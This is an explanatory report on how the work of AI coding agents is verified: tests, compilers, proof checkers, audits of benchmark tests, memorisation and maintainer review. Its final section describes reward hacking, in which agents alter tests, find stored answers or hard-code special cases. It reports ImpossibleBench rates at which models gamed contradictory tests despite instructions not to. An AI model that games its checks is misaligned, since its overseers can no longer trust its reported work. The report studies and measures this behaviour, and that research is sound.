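Franzen (2026) reports in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 has since scored 49.1% in Anthropic's launch comparison, against 42.8% for GPT-6 Astra and 41.1% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. Fable ran at its second-highest effort setting and Carbon at medium, so their scores do not compare each model at its best. At its highest setting, Fable cost an average of $44.70 per task and scored lower than at the setting below.

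Fable's 49.1% is an average score, not the share of its patches that a maintainer would merge. A patch that fails any essential criterion scores zero, and a patch that meets all the essential criteria scores the weighted share of all criteria it meets, which is at most 100%. The average therefore can't exceed the share of mergeable patches, so at least 49.1% of Fable's patches were mergeable by the benchmark's standard. The share could be higher. For example, a model would score about 49% if 60% of its patches were mergeable and those patches averaged 82%.

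These criteria take far more work than reusing old tests. Maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each of the first version's 150 tasks, while Jimenez and colleagues collected most of their tasks automatically. The extra work also showed that a merged repair is not always a good reference solution. In 80% of version 2.0's tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project merged, and reviewers often found subtle cases that the original programmers had missed. In one project, an agent auditing the tasks found a security hole in the merged code, and Cognition reported it to the maintainers.

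## Checking code with compilers, reference programs and proof checkers

A project's tests cover only the inputs somebody thought to try. Programmers have other automatic checks, which differ widely in how much passing them proves.

### What a pass establishes

A parser reads the text of a program and rejects it if it breaks the language's grammar. A type checker, which is part of many compilers, tracks whether each value is a number, a piece of text or something else, and rejects code that uses one kind where the language requires another. A reference program is an existing program that does the same job as the code being checked, so a harness can run both on the same inputs and compare the results. A proof checker needs a formal specification, which is an exact statement of what the code must do, and a proof that the code does it. It accepts the proof only if every step follows.

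The calendar function `to_minutes`, which converts "1h30m" into 90, shows what each check can miss.

| Check | What a pass establishes | An error it catches | An error it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parser | The text is well formed | A missing bracket | A misspelled variable name |
| Type checker | The code is free of one class of errors | Returning the text "120" instead of the number 120 | Returning 2 for "2h" |
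| Reference program | The two programs agree on the inputs tried | Returning 2 for "2h", if the harness tries "2h" | A fault on an untried input, or one that both programs share |
| Proof checker | The code meets the specification on every input | A wrong result for "45m", even if nobody thought to try it | Anything the specification leaves out |

Suppose the specification requires code to convert text with *h* hours, *m* minutes or both to 60*h* + *m*, counting a missing part as zero. Patch B, which returned 0 for "abc", meets this specification because the specification doesn't cover text with neither hours nor minutes. A proof that the patch meets the specification would be valid, but a typing mistake would still produce a zero-length meeting.

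The stronger checks also take more work to set up. A compiler comes with the language, but a reference program exists only if someone has already solved the problem, and a specification has to be written for each new piece of code.

### Compiler errors as feedback

The simplest way to constrain an agent with a compiler is to let it compile its code, read the error messages and try again. Mündler, He and colleagues measured one round of this in *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (2025). They collected 292 short programs that had failed to compile in TypeScript, a language with a type checker. They gave each program and its error message to six models and asked each model for a corrected version.

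Gemma 2 2B, the smallest model, got 98 of the programs to compile. Qwen2.5 32B got 256 to compile, but only about 191 of those passed their unit tests, so about a quarter were still wrong. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and an agent working in a loop would get more attempts, so current agents should do much better. But an agent can still learn from an error message only why the code won't compile, which may have little to do with what the user wanted.

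### Blocking errors while the model writes

A compiler's rules can also constrain the model before it finishes the program. A model writes code one token at a time, drawing each token from a list of candidates with different probabilities. Type-constrained decoding, the method that Mündler and colleagues developed, adds a check to every draw:

1. The model draws a token.
2. A checker works out whether the program so far, with this token added, could still be completed into one that passes the type checker.
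3. If it could not, the harness sets that token's probability to zero and draws another.

An ordinary compiler can't do the second step because it checks only finished programs. The researchers built a checker that records the variables declared so far and searches for operations that would convert the current value to the type required next.

In one example, a model is writing a function that checks whether a piece of text is a whole number. It has converted the text into a number called `num` and has just written `parseInt(num`, but `parseInt` accepts only text.

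| Possible continuation | Grammar check | Type check | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| `;` | Rejects | Rejects | The bracket is still open |
| `ber` | Accepts | Rejects | No variable is called `number` |
| `()` | Accepts | Rejects | A number is not a function |
| `, 10)` | Accepts | Rejects | `parseInt` would receive a number |
| `.toString()` | Accepts | Accepts | This turns the number into text |

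Without the constraint, CodeLlama 34B wrote `, 10)`, and the program did not compile. With it, the model wrote `.toString()`.

On two sets of short programming exercises, type-constrained decoding cut compilation errors by an average of 75% on the first and 52% on the second. About 94% of the errors were type errors, so enforcing grammar perfectly would have removed less than a tenth of them. When models wrote new code, the share of programs that passed their unit tests rose much less, by an average of 3.5% in relative terms (Qwen2.5 went from 79.6% to 81.8% on the first set). When models repaired code that had failed to compile, the share that passed rose by 37% in relative terms. The median time to write a program rose by 39% on the first set and 52% on the second.

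Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026) later tested the same six models in *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* and found that the method made them worse. At the setting with the least randomness, Qwen2.5 passed the unit tests on 82.3% of the first set without the constraint and 72.3% with it. The researchers attribute the worse results to the checker, which supports only part of TypeScript. For example, it rejects calls to functions defined later in the program, which TypeScript allows. A model that would otherwise write such a call has to continue with code to which it assigns a low probability, and it sometimes runs out of time or tokens before finishing.

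The two experiments also applied the constraint differently, which probably explains much of the disagreement. Mündler and colleagues kept every program that compiled without help and used the constraint only to rewrite the ones that didn't. Since a program that doesn't compile always fails its tests, rewriting it couldn't lower the score. Biagiola and colleagues constrained every program, including those the model would have got right without the constraint.

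A complete checker, meaning one that accepts every valid program, avoids this problem. When Biagiola and colleagues used one to constrain grammar alone, correctness improved by 2.5% for a 32-billion-parameter model and by up to 54% for a 2-billion-parameter one. With incomplete versions of the checker, correctness fell by as much as 97%. A designer whose checker is incomplete should therefore let the model write freely at first and constrain it only on retries. Even then, the gain may be small, because Qwen2.5's unconstrained programs already compiled about 98% of the time.

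### A compiler tested against another compiler

In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, published by Anthropic in February 2026, Carlini had 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 write a C compiler from scratch, with existing tests and a reference program to guide them. The compiler had to be able to compile the kernel (the core) of the Linux operating system. The agents had no internet access.

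Each agent worked in its own container on a copy of the shared code. To claim a job, it created a small file with the job's name so the others would choose something else. When it finished, it merged its changes with theirs, and the harness started a new session. No agent directed the others. Over two weeks, nearly 2,000 sessions produced about 100,000 lines of code and cost just under $20,000.

Carlini spent most of the effort on the agents' environment, especially the tests. These came largely from existing compiler test suites, which gave each agent a different failure to work on. The harness printed only a few lines per test run to keep the agents' prompts short. A fast mode ran 1% or 10% of the tests. Each agent got a different sample, which stayed the same between runs so that the agent could tell when a change broke something. Late in the project, new features often broke old ones,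 so Carlini added stricter automatic checks on every change.

Once the compiler passed 99% of the tests, each agent took a different open-source program and tried to get it to compile. The kernel was harder to divide among the agents because it was one enormous job. Every agent hit the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote the others' fixes.

Carlini solved this with GCC, an established C compiler. A C compiler translates each source file separately, so one kernel can contain files from both compilers:

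1. The harness compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with the new compiler.
2. If the kernel worked, the fault was not in the files from the new compiler.
3. If the kernel broke, the harness compiled some of those files with GCC instead and tried again, which narrowed the search.

If exactly one of 512 files is at fault, halving the number of suspect files with each build finds it in nine builds. Because the files were chosen at random, the agents could also work on different faults at once. Some faults appeared only when two particular files were both compiled with the new compiler, and finding these pairs required another search.

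The finished compiler could build a working Linux kernel for three families of processor, along with several large programs and the game Doom. But much still failed or fell short:

- One early stage of starting Linux on x86 processors needs code that fits in 32 kilobytes. The new compiler's version took more than 60, so it called GCC for that stage.
- Its assembler and linker, which turn a compiler's output into a finished program, still had faults. The demonstration used GCC's.
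- It could not build every project.
- The programs it produced were less efficient than GCC's, even with all its optimizations on and all of GCC's off.
- Its own code was reasonable but well below the standard of an expert programmer.

Carlini tried hard to fix several of these problems, but new features and repairs kept breaking what already worked. The method can't detect the last two problems, because comparing whether two kernels work can locate a fault but can't reveal that the code is slow or hard to maintain. A working kernel also doesn't prove that every file is right, since a fault may lie in code that the trial never ran.

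A proof could cover those cases. *Testing, Credible Compilation, and Verification in the Axon Verified Compiler in Lean* (2026) describes Axon, a compiler with machine-checked proofs that the code it generates is correct. Claude Code wrote the compiler and the proofs in Lean, a programming language and proof assistant. Levine, who posted the abstract to a discussion group on compilers, thought it "a wee bit aggressive" to suggest that such proofs make testing unnecessary.

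### Formal specifications for real repairs

Ordinary software projects rarely have formal specifications. Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-PROOF*, used agents to write them for all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. One task comes from Matplotlib, a library for drawing graphs, which cut off part of certain histograms because it calculated the edges of the graph from a simplified set of points. The specification requires the function to return a box that contains every point and has a point on each of its sides. For the left and right sides, this means:

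*x*ₗ ≤ *x* ≤ *x*ᵣ for every point (*x*, *y*), and some point has *x* = *x*ₗ and some point has *x* = *x*ᵣ

The second half is essential. Without it, a function that always returned an enormous box would meet the specification.

The agents that wrote these specifications could see the reference solution and the hidden tests. The researchers then required a proof that the repaired code met each specification, and confirmed that the old, faulty code did not. Language models also searched for wrong code that each specification would accept and correct code that it would reject.

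Ma and colleagues then gave the 500 tasks to Claude Opus 4.8 under different conditions. In the table, the figures for formal specifications are averages over three proof tools. The plain-language specifications use EARS, a format with fixed sentence patterns such as "When the text contains no minutes, the function shall count them as zero".

| What the agent had | Passed the hidden tests | Passed the tests and a second check | Second check |
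|---|---|---|---|
| The issue only | 85.0% | 58.2% | Audit |
| Its own plain-language specification | 84.2% | 57.2% | Audit |
| Its own formal specification | 84.8% | 84.7% | Proof |
| A correct plain-language specification | 97.8% | 80.0% | Audit |
| A correct formal specification | 95.1% | 94.2% | Proof |

In the audit, a model wrote new tests for each patch that had passed the hidden tests. A new test counted against a patch only if the patch failed it and the reference solution passed. In the issue-only setting, this lowered the score from 85.0% to 58.2%. The auditor overturned 134 of the 425 passing patches, or 31.5%. Ma and colleagues report this share as 26.8%, but that is the share of all 500 tasks. Some of the overturned patches may be acceptable, since a vague issue can have more than one good solution, but the result suggests that the hidden tests miss many faults.

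Writing its own specification didn't help the agent. Its code nearly always met its own formal specification, but that proves little if the specification is wrong. When the researchers had the agent write specifications from the issue alone, only 56% passed an audit by other models. The most common fault, in 42.5% of cases, was covering only part of what the issue required. For `to_minutes`, such a specification could cover missing minutes but not missing hours, and Patch C would meet it.

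A correct formal specification raised the agent's success on the hidden tests from 85.0% to 95.1%. Telling the agent only which functions and files to change raised success to 88.2%, so part of the gain came from knowing where to look. The specifications may also have settled details that the issue left open, since the agents that wrote them had seen the answer. The plain-language version led to an even higher score, so the formal notation itself did not explain the improvement on the tests.

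Ma and colleagues argue that only formal specifications close the gap between passing the tests and being correct. The last two rows of the table seem to support this, but each row uses a different check. The auditor could overturn a patch for any difference from the reference solution, while a proof covers only what is in the specification. It would be fairer to audit the patches that have proofs in the same way.

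The proofs also have gaps. Two of the three tools can't check the project's Python code directly, so the agent proves a version in another language, and models judge whether the submitted patch does the same thing. The proofs also rely on assumptions about the existing functions that the new code calls, and the researchers tested these assumptions but did not prove them. On 22 of the 266 Python tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, all three tools failed because the change, such as renaming or moving code, didn't affect any value that the specification could describe.

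### Eleven days under a proof checker

Agents can work for a long time under a proof checker because they can build on each step it accepts. In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents spent 11 days writing a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is a whole number greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first proof in 1995, and the agents' task was to rewrite a simplified version of it so that a computer could check every step. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, people wrote only the one-line statement of the goal and occasionally commented on priorities.

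According to Anthropic's announcement, the first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. The agents succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform that organizes the work as a graph of theorems. An agent could prove one theorem by assuming the simpler ones below it, which other agents proved separately, and Lean checked each proof.

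The final proof uses 29,511 theorems. If each had even a 0.1% chance of error, the proof would almost certainly contain a mistake without the checker. When the checker rejects a wrong proof, the agent loses only the time it takes to try again.

A false statement can waste much more time, because no amount of work will prove it, so other agents usually reviewed a statement before anyone tried to prove it. On the last day, one reviewer approved a false statement after arguing that a particular case would work. Another agent calculated that case and found a counterexample before anyone had written a proof.

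The platform marked the theorem as proved after checking each proof only against the statements directly below it. Working outside the platform, Anthropic's team recompiled everything and then built it as a single project. The build would fail if the proof contained a placeholder or relied on anything beyond Lean's three standard axioms, the basic assumptions of ordinary Lean mathematics. Two outside tools then checked the result. One was a separately written version of Lean's kernel, the small core program that checks proofs.

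The limit on axioms guards against faults in Lean itself. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a very short false proof that Lean appeared to accept. For one operation on text, Lean's logical definition gave an empty result while its compiled code returned the whole text. The mismatch produced a contradiction, from which anything can be proved. The list of axioms revealed the trick because it included an extra axiom that amounted to trusting the compiler. The kernel was not at fault, and Lean's developers fixed the problem within five days.

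As with the C compiler, checking the work did not make it tidy. The proof is about 13 million lines long, and about a fifth of the lines in its proof files duplicate material elsewhere in the project. Anthropic published Claude's own assessment that the proof is "not readable as mathematics".

### Deciding what the specification should say

A person still has to decide whether the statement the computer checked is the one they wanted. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, gives a version of Fermat's theorem that looks right but is false because it covers all natural numbers, which in Lean include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts it as a well-formed statement, though no valid proof of it can exist. An error that makes a statement too weak is more dangerous, because the proof may succeed. The specification that allowed an enormous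 box would be too weak in this way.

A program can check that a proof establishes the intended theorem if somebody has already written a trustworthy statement of it. Comparator, one of the two outside tools that checked the Fermat proof, takes a file with the intended statement, a file with the proof and a list of permitted axioms, according to its page on Reservoir. It confirmed that the agents had proved the statement in the first file. That statement is one line long, so a mathematician can check it by reading it.

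Other statements are much harder to check. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's staff directed dozens of agents for 24 days to produce a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The work exposed 34 noteworthy problems in the published record. But the statement of the theorem depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the 26 exceptional groups on the list. He thought the best evidence that the statement was right was that the agents had managed to prove it.

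Sometimes the checked statement isn't the advertised result. OpenAI released Lean code with 290 of its theorems in October 2026, and Xena reports that in about 38 cases the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did, but a reader who knew only that the paper came with Lean code could easily assume so. Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers*, a collection of research papers that AI has translated into Lean, carries a warning that people still need to check whether the statements match the originals.

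Mathematicians can compare a formal theorem with the published one. A programmer writing a specification for `to_minutes` has no such reference and must decide whether "1h75m" means 135 minutes or is a typing mistake. A proof checker would accept code that correctly implements either choice.

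## Finding out whether the tests accept wrong work or reject right work

A test suite can pass wrong work, which is a false acceptance, or fail right work, which is a false rejection. Patch C, which repaired `to_minutes` for missing minutes but not for missing hours, would be falsely accepted if the project tested only "2h". If the test for "abc" required the exact error message "invalid duration", Patch A could be falsely rejected for wording the error differently, even though the issue didn't specify a message.

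### Correcting a pass rate

Let *a* be the share of wrong work that a verifier accepts, and *r* the share of right work that it rejects. If *c* is the true share of right work, the observed pass rate *A* is the right work that passes plus the wrong work that passes:

*A* = *c*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *c*)*a*

Solving for *c* gives the correction:

*c* = (*A* − *a*) / (1 − *r* − *a*)

To use invented rates, suppose an agent passes 80% of its tasks, and the tests accept 30% of wrong work and reject 5% of right work. The share of tasks the agent gets right is then *c* = (0.80 − 0.30) / (1 − 0.05 − 0.30) = 0.77. The score is only three points too high because the agent produces little wrong work for the tests to accept. An agent that is right 20% of the time would score 43% on the same tests, more than twice its true rate.

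If *a* + *r* = 1, right and wrong work pass equally often, so the pass rate does not depend on *c*. If *a* + *r* is less than 1, the better agent always scores higher when both rates are the same for the two agents. The worse agent can score higher only if *a* or *r* differs between them.

Most audits report only the share of passing work that is wrong, which is very different from both *a* and *r*. In the example with the 80% score, the tests accept 30% of wrong work, but only about 9% of the work that passes is wrong. The tests also reject 5% of right work, and about 19% of the work that fails is right.

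### Searching the passes for wrong patches

The first large automatic audits examined SWE-bench Verified, the 500 tasks that 93 software developers had helped OpenAI select. *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to write additional tests. The model first identified the file, then the function, then the lines where a new test belonged, and wrote the test using the issue, the nearby code and the existing tests. The researchers ran the new tests on the reference solution and on patches that had passed the old tests. When a patch's results differed from the reference solution's, two researchers read the code to decide whether the old tests were too weak.

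One task asked for a curve-fitting function that can handle missing data. The project's test covered only data with gaps in both *x* and *y*. One agent's patch passed, but it removed the gaps from each column separately and gave an error if the columns then had different lengths. A new test with gaps only in *x* exposed the fault.

The researchers found weak tests in 26 of the 500 tasks. Agents had submitted 584 passing patches for those 26 tasks, and 92 of them (16%) were wrong. The 16% applies only to those 26 tasks, not to the whole benchmark. The harness also parsed some test logs incorrectly, for example by treating a comment as a test name, and this let 79 wrong patches pass.

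Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, found many more wrong patches by deliberately trying to fool the tests:

1. GPT-5 wrote new tests from the issue, the reference solution and the existing tests. It then loosened any that depended on incidental details of the reference solution, such as the wording of an error message.
2. A program traced which nearby lines of code affected the change or depended on it. GPT-5 wrote tests for the lines that no test had run.
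3. GPT-5 wrote altered versions of the reference solution that still passed the old tests. Three models voted on whether each version was wrong or just a different way to do the same thing.
4. If a wrong version passed the new tests, GPT-5 added a test to catch it. If an equivalent version failed, GPT-5 loosened the test responsible.

Thirty agents produced 11,041 patches that passed the old tests, and the final tests rejected 2,184 of them (19.8%). The tests from *UTBoost* rejected only 105 of the same patches. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2% and it dropped to fifth place, so the old tests had inflated some agents' scores more than others'. The researchers read 100 of the rejected patches and classified 47 as logic errors and 35 as incomplete repairs.

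Stricter tests can also reject right work. The researchers inspected their new tests for all 500 tasks, found that the tests for 53 of them were too closely tied to the reference solution, and corrected those tests before reporting the main results. They call this a false rejection rate of 10.6%, but Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair* that 53 out of 500 is a share of tasks. The share of right patches that those tests would have rejected is unknown.

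### When a difference from the reference is a fault

Both audits used the reference solution to decide what a patch should do, but a reference solution can also include choices that the task does not require. One Django task is to change how the program passes a password to a database tool. The reference solution converts the password to text first, but 25 passing patches do not. Those patches fail a new test in *SWE-ABS* that supplies a number as the password. They are wrong only if the program has to support numeric passwords, and the researchers' summary of the issue does not mention them.

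People often can't settle such cases either. Wu and colleagues describe an earlier audit, PatchDiff, that compared 877 passing patches with the reference solutions and found suspicious differences in 260. Its researchers read 77 of these and judged 22 wrong and four right, but could not decide about the other 51.

*TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tries to separate real faults from harmless differences. For each passing patch, an agent lists what the task requires and writes tests for requirements that the patch may not meet. It keeps a test only if the reference solution passes it. A second agent then checks that the task statement requires the tested behavior, without inferring requirements from the reference solution. The patch counts as wrong if it fails a test that meets both conditions.

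| Audit | Passing patches examined | Judged wrong |
|---|---|---|
| *UTBoost*, SWE-bench Verified | 584, from 26 tasks with weak tests | 92 (16%) |
| *SWE-ABS*, SWE-bench Verified | 11,041, from 30 agents | 2,184 (20%) |
| *TestJack*, SWE-bench Verified | 805, from GPT-5.6 Sol | 61 (8%) |
| *TestJack*, SWE-Bench Pro | 751, from GPT-5.6 Sol | 219 (29%) |
| *TestJack*, DeepSWE | 2,848, from several models | 1,240 (44%) |

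DeepSWE has the highest rate in the table. Its 113 tasks and their tests were written from scratch to avoid the weak tests that come with old repairs. In one task, the agent has to let users assign values to a list in reverse order. The official tests supplied the values from a separate list. One patch passed these tests but failed when a user reversed a list using its own values, because the patch changed the list while still reading from it.

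The 8% and 20% figures for SWE-bench Verified come from different agents' patches as well as different rules, so the rules may explain only part of the gap. SWE-PROOF's audit, which counted differences from the reference solution against a patch, overturned 31.5% of passes on the same tasks. Even small changes in method can affect the results. Yao and colleagues also tried a shortcut that examines a few patches per task and runs the resulting tests on all the others. On DeepSWE, the shortcut rejected 1,822 patches, compared with 1,240 for the original method, and the two agreed on only about 900 rejections. The researchers attribute the disagreement mainly to task statements that left some behavior unclear.

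### Searching the failures for right patches

OpenAI looked for tests that reject correct work in SWE-bench Verified. It selected 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs, and at least six software engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 82 of the tasks (59.4%). The tests required one particular implementation in 35.5% of the 138 tasks and checked for something the issue did not specify in another 18.8%. A further 5.1% had other faults.

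One of the overly narrow tests came from Pylint, a program that checks Python code. The test imports a function called `get_annotation`, which the original programmer happened to create while fixing the problem. An agent that fixes it without creating a function of that name fails the test immediately. In SymPy, a mathematics library, one change resolved three issues. The benchmark gave agents only one of those issues but kept the tests for all three.

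Because OpenAI chose tasks that its model often failed, the 59.4% rate can't be assumed to hold for the other 362 tasks. But the 82 faulty tasks alone make up 16% of the benchmark. An agent that solved every other task and none of these would score 83.6%, and the best score at the time was 80.9%.

*What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured both kinds of error in SWE-Gym, a collection of tasks for training agents. Two models examined every check in the tests that fail before a repair and must pass after it. When either model suspected that a check was too strict, agents wrote other repairs that followed the issue and ran the tests on them. In 1,091 of 2,001 tasks, the tests rejected a repair that at least one model considered reasonable. That count may be somewhat high, because when two of the researchers reviewed 45 suspect checks without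 seeing the models' verdicts, both agreed with the models on only 33. The audit also examined 1,854 repairs that passed the tests. It confirmed that 26% were wrong and could not classify another 37%.

Tests that reject right work are often found in tasks that an agent never solves. In a sample of SWE-Gym tasks, 74% of those that a small model failed in all eight attempts had a test that rejected right work, compared with 20% of those it sometimes solved. For some tasks, the researchers added the missing requirement to the issue without changing the tests. The model then passed about two more of its eight attempts on average, and on one task, adding a single sentence raised its passes from zero to seven. Models trained on the audited tasks later scored 2.4 points higher on SWE-bench Verified than models trained on the original ones.

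Machine-written tests can greatly change the balance between accepting wrong work and rejecting right work. In *SWEPatchTest*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked agents to write tests for 619 tasks and ran those tests on 82,579 patches. About a third of the patches had passed the official tests.

| Tests written by | Wrong patches rejected | Right patches accepted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.6% | 50.2% |
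| Claude Opus 4.8 | 74.1% | 76.5% |

If 80% of an agent's patches were right, the agent would score about 42% on tests like GPT-5.6 Sol's and 66% on tests like Claude's. GPT-5.6 Sol's tests detected the original fault, accepted every right patch and rejected every wrong one on only 9.2% of tasks, which was still the best result. In one task, about the addresses a web server listens on, its tests rejected right patches for not raising an error when the user left a setting empty, though the issue did not ask for one.

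These figures measure agreement with the official tests, which have faults of their own. The researchers removed tasks whose official tests looked weak or too narrow, but some patches probably still have the wrong label.

### Passing from memory

A model may also pass because its training data included the answer. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue does not explicitly request. In its written reasoning, the model recalled that a later version of Django had introduced a parameter with that name.

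OpenAI then had GPT-5 prompt three other models about each task, for up to 15 rounds, to draw out what they had memorized. All three reproduced some details that could only have come from training. Gemini 3 Flash gave the issue's text and the exact fix for one task when given only the task's ID.

Training exposure and faulty tests make each other worse. A test that requires an unstated function name rejects most correct patches, but accepts those from a model that memorized the name in training. That model therefore has a lower *r* than other models, and correcting all their scores with one average *r* would leave its advantage in place. An audit of the patches would not reveal the problem either, because the memorized repair is correct.

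### Whether correct code is usable

In METR's study of 18 real tasks, none of the 15 patches that the researchers read was ready to use, including the four that had passed the tests. METR estimated that those four needed another 26 minutes of work on average. The original tasks had taken programmers an average of 1.3 hours, so the agent had saved some of the work. Problems with documentation, formatting and missing tests were about as common in the four patches that passed as in the 11 that failed, and one of the four also got the main function wrong.

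That study had few patches, and METR's own staff judged them. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers reviewed 296 patches by five models for 95 SWE-bench Verified tasks. The tasks came from three projects that the maintainers work on. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch, and METR told them to ignore missing tests.

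Maintainers don't always agree with one another or with past decisions. METR therefore mixed in 47 human patches that the projects had merged, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would not merge roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. On average, the models scored 24 points lower with maintainers than on the tests, and 35 points lower without the adjustment.

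The maintainers rejected some patches because they did not fix the issue or broke other code, and others because the code was too long or ignored the project's conventions. The mix changed with newer models:

- Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but more of its passing patches failed to fix the issue.
- Claude Opus 4 had few more patches accepted than 3.7 Sonnet, but many of its rejected patches had only poor code quality, where the older model's had failed the tests.
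- Claude Sonnet 4.5 mainly improved the quality of the code.
- GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse than that of the Anthropic models.

Test scores rose about 10 points a year faster than maintainers' acceptance rate, but the evidence for this is weak. When METR included only models that were the best available at their release, the difference shrank to 4 points, with a margin of error several times larger.

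Each model had one attempt, whereas a human programmer would normally revise a patch after a maintainer's comments, so METR does not conclude that the models could not write acceptable patches. The newest model in the study, Sonnet 4.5, dates from September 2025. Claude Fable 5.2 has since met maintainers' essential criteria on at least 49.1% of the larger tasks in FrontierCode 2.0.

METR also asked the maintainers to review 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues. They found acceptable patches for only one issue, though with so small a sample the true share could be as high as 19%. OpenAI's much higher figure counted faulty tests on tasks chosen because a model kept failing them, while METR counted acceptable patches among ordinary failures.

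### How to audit a verifier

An audit of the tests first needs a definition of right work. A messy patch that fixes the issue is right if the standard is how the code behaves, but wrong if the standard is whether a maintainer would merge it. Once the standard is set, a designer can estimate how often the tests accept wrong work and how often they reject right work in five steps.

1. **Try known good alternatives.** Somebody who has seen neither the tests nor the reference solution should solve the task from the instructions alone. If that solution fails, either it contains a mistake or the tests demand something unstated. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) used this method to confirm repairs to the benchmark that OpenAI had stopped recommending. In 404 hours of work, 23 engineers reviewed the suspected faults. The project repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and discarded another 89.

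2. **Try plausible wrong answers.** For `to_minutes`, these would include the unchanged code and Patches B and C. A designer can find more by reading the verifier and looking for what it doesn't check. *Veritas* (2026) describes an agent that does this and then runs its wrong answers through the real verifier. It found faults in 27 of 82 tasks from Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark with a scoring program for each task. One program was supposed to penalize an agent for listing the wrong genes, but it ignored every gene that was not on the correct list, so wrong guesses cost nothing. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, six of the 66 tasks accepted a damaged output.

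3. **Read a random sample of passes.** Automatic searches miss some faults. In OpenAI's review of SWE-Bench Pro, engineers reported tests that checked too little as the main problem in 9.4% of the tasks, and the agent-assisted review in 4.1%. The reviewers should not know which agent did the work, and they should be able to answer "undecided".

4. **Read a random sample of failures.** Designers tend to skip this because they assume that the agent was at fault. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) reports 28 faults in its own verifiers, 24 of which rejected right work. In all but one case, the researchers had first blamed the model. A useful warning sign is several separately written solutions that agree with one another but not with the verifier, although they may also share a mistake.

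5. **Publish both error rates with their counts.** The report should give the number of undecided cases and say which agents produced the work.

The two samples are enough to calculate everything in the correction formula. Suppose that 80% of an agent's attempts pass, and that reviewers find 10 wrong patches among 100 passes and 5 right ones among 100 failures. The true share of right patches is 0.80 × 0.90 + 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.73. Wrong patches that pass make up 8% of all attempts, and all wrong patches make up 27%, so *a* is 0.08 / 0.27, or about 0.30. Right patches that fail make up 1% of all attempts, so *r* is 0.01 / 0.73, or about 0.014. With samples of this size, the true share of passes that are wrong could be anywhere from about 5% to 18%. If the reviewers had also been undecided about 20 other passes, the share in the sample itself would be between 10% and 30%.

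Error rates from one set of patches may not hold for another. Wu and colleagues review several evaluations of PATCH-SIM, an automatic patch filter. It rejected none of 29 correct program-generated patches, 16 of 194 correct patches written by developers, and three of ten correct patches in a later test. Using it to choose among repairs lowered the number of correct top choices from 176 to 127. A designer who changes the agent or the kind of task should therefore take new samples before reusing the old correction.

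## Preventing the agent from passing the check without doing the task

Incorrect work can pass a test by accident, as Patch C would if the project tested only "2h". An agent can also target the test itself, which researchers call reward hacking or gaming the verifier. It may alter the tests, find a stored copy of the answer, or write special cases for the tests, such as a line that returns 120 for "2h" without fixing the fault.

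When an agent games the tests, the correction for faulty tests becomes unreliable, because *a*, the share of wrong work the tests accept, depends on the agent as well as the tests. Suppose an agent is right half the time and the tests reject 5% of its right work. It scores 62.5% if the tests accept 30% of its wrong work, and 82.5% if gaming raises that share to 70%.

The agent's motive doesn't affect this arithmetic. NIST, the US standards agency, therefore defines cheating on an evaluation by what the evaluator intended, whether or not the prompt ruled out the shortcut. But to repair a verifier, a designer needs to know what went wrong. In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) confirm gaming only if there is evidence that the agent knowingly used a specific bypass in a way that bore on its grade. In one case, an agent passed even though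 it put the tests it had to write in a new file instead of the required one. The researchers treated that as a fault in the verifier.

### Tasks that only gaming can pass

Deciding whether an agent gamed a test usually takes a close reading of its work. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids this by using tasks whose tests contradict the instructions. An agent can pass these tests only by violating the instructions, so any pass shows gaming.

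The benchmark has 349 tasks based on SWE-bench Verified and 103 based on LiveCodeBench, a set of short programming problems. Each task comes in two versions. The one-off version changes one expected value. For example, a test might require "2h" to give 121 instead of 120. The conflicting version keeps the original test and adds a contradictory copy, so "2h" must give both 120 and 121. For the SWE-bench tasks, the researchers discarded any version that the reference solution or the unchanged code could pass. Agents could read and edit the tests, but were told to leave them alone, and to stop and explain if a test was wrong.

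| Model | One-off SWE-bench tasks passed by gaming |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 48% |
| o3 | 39% |

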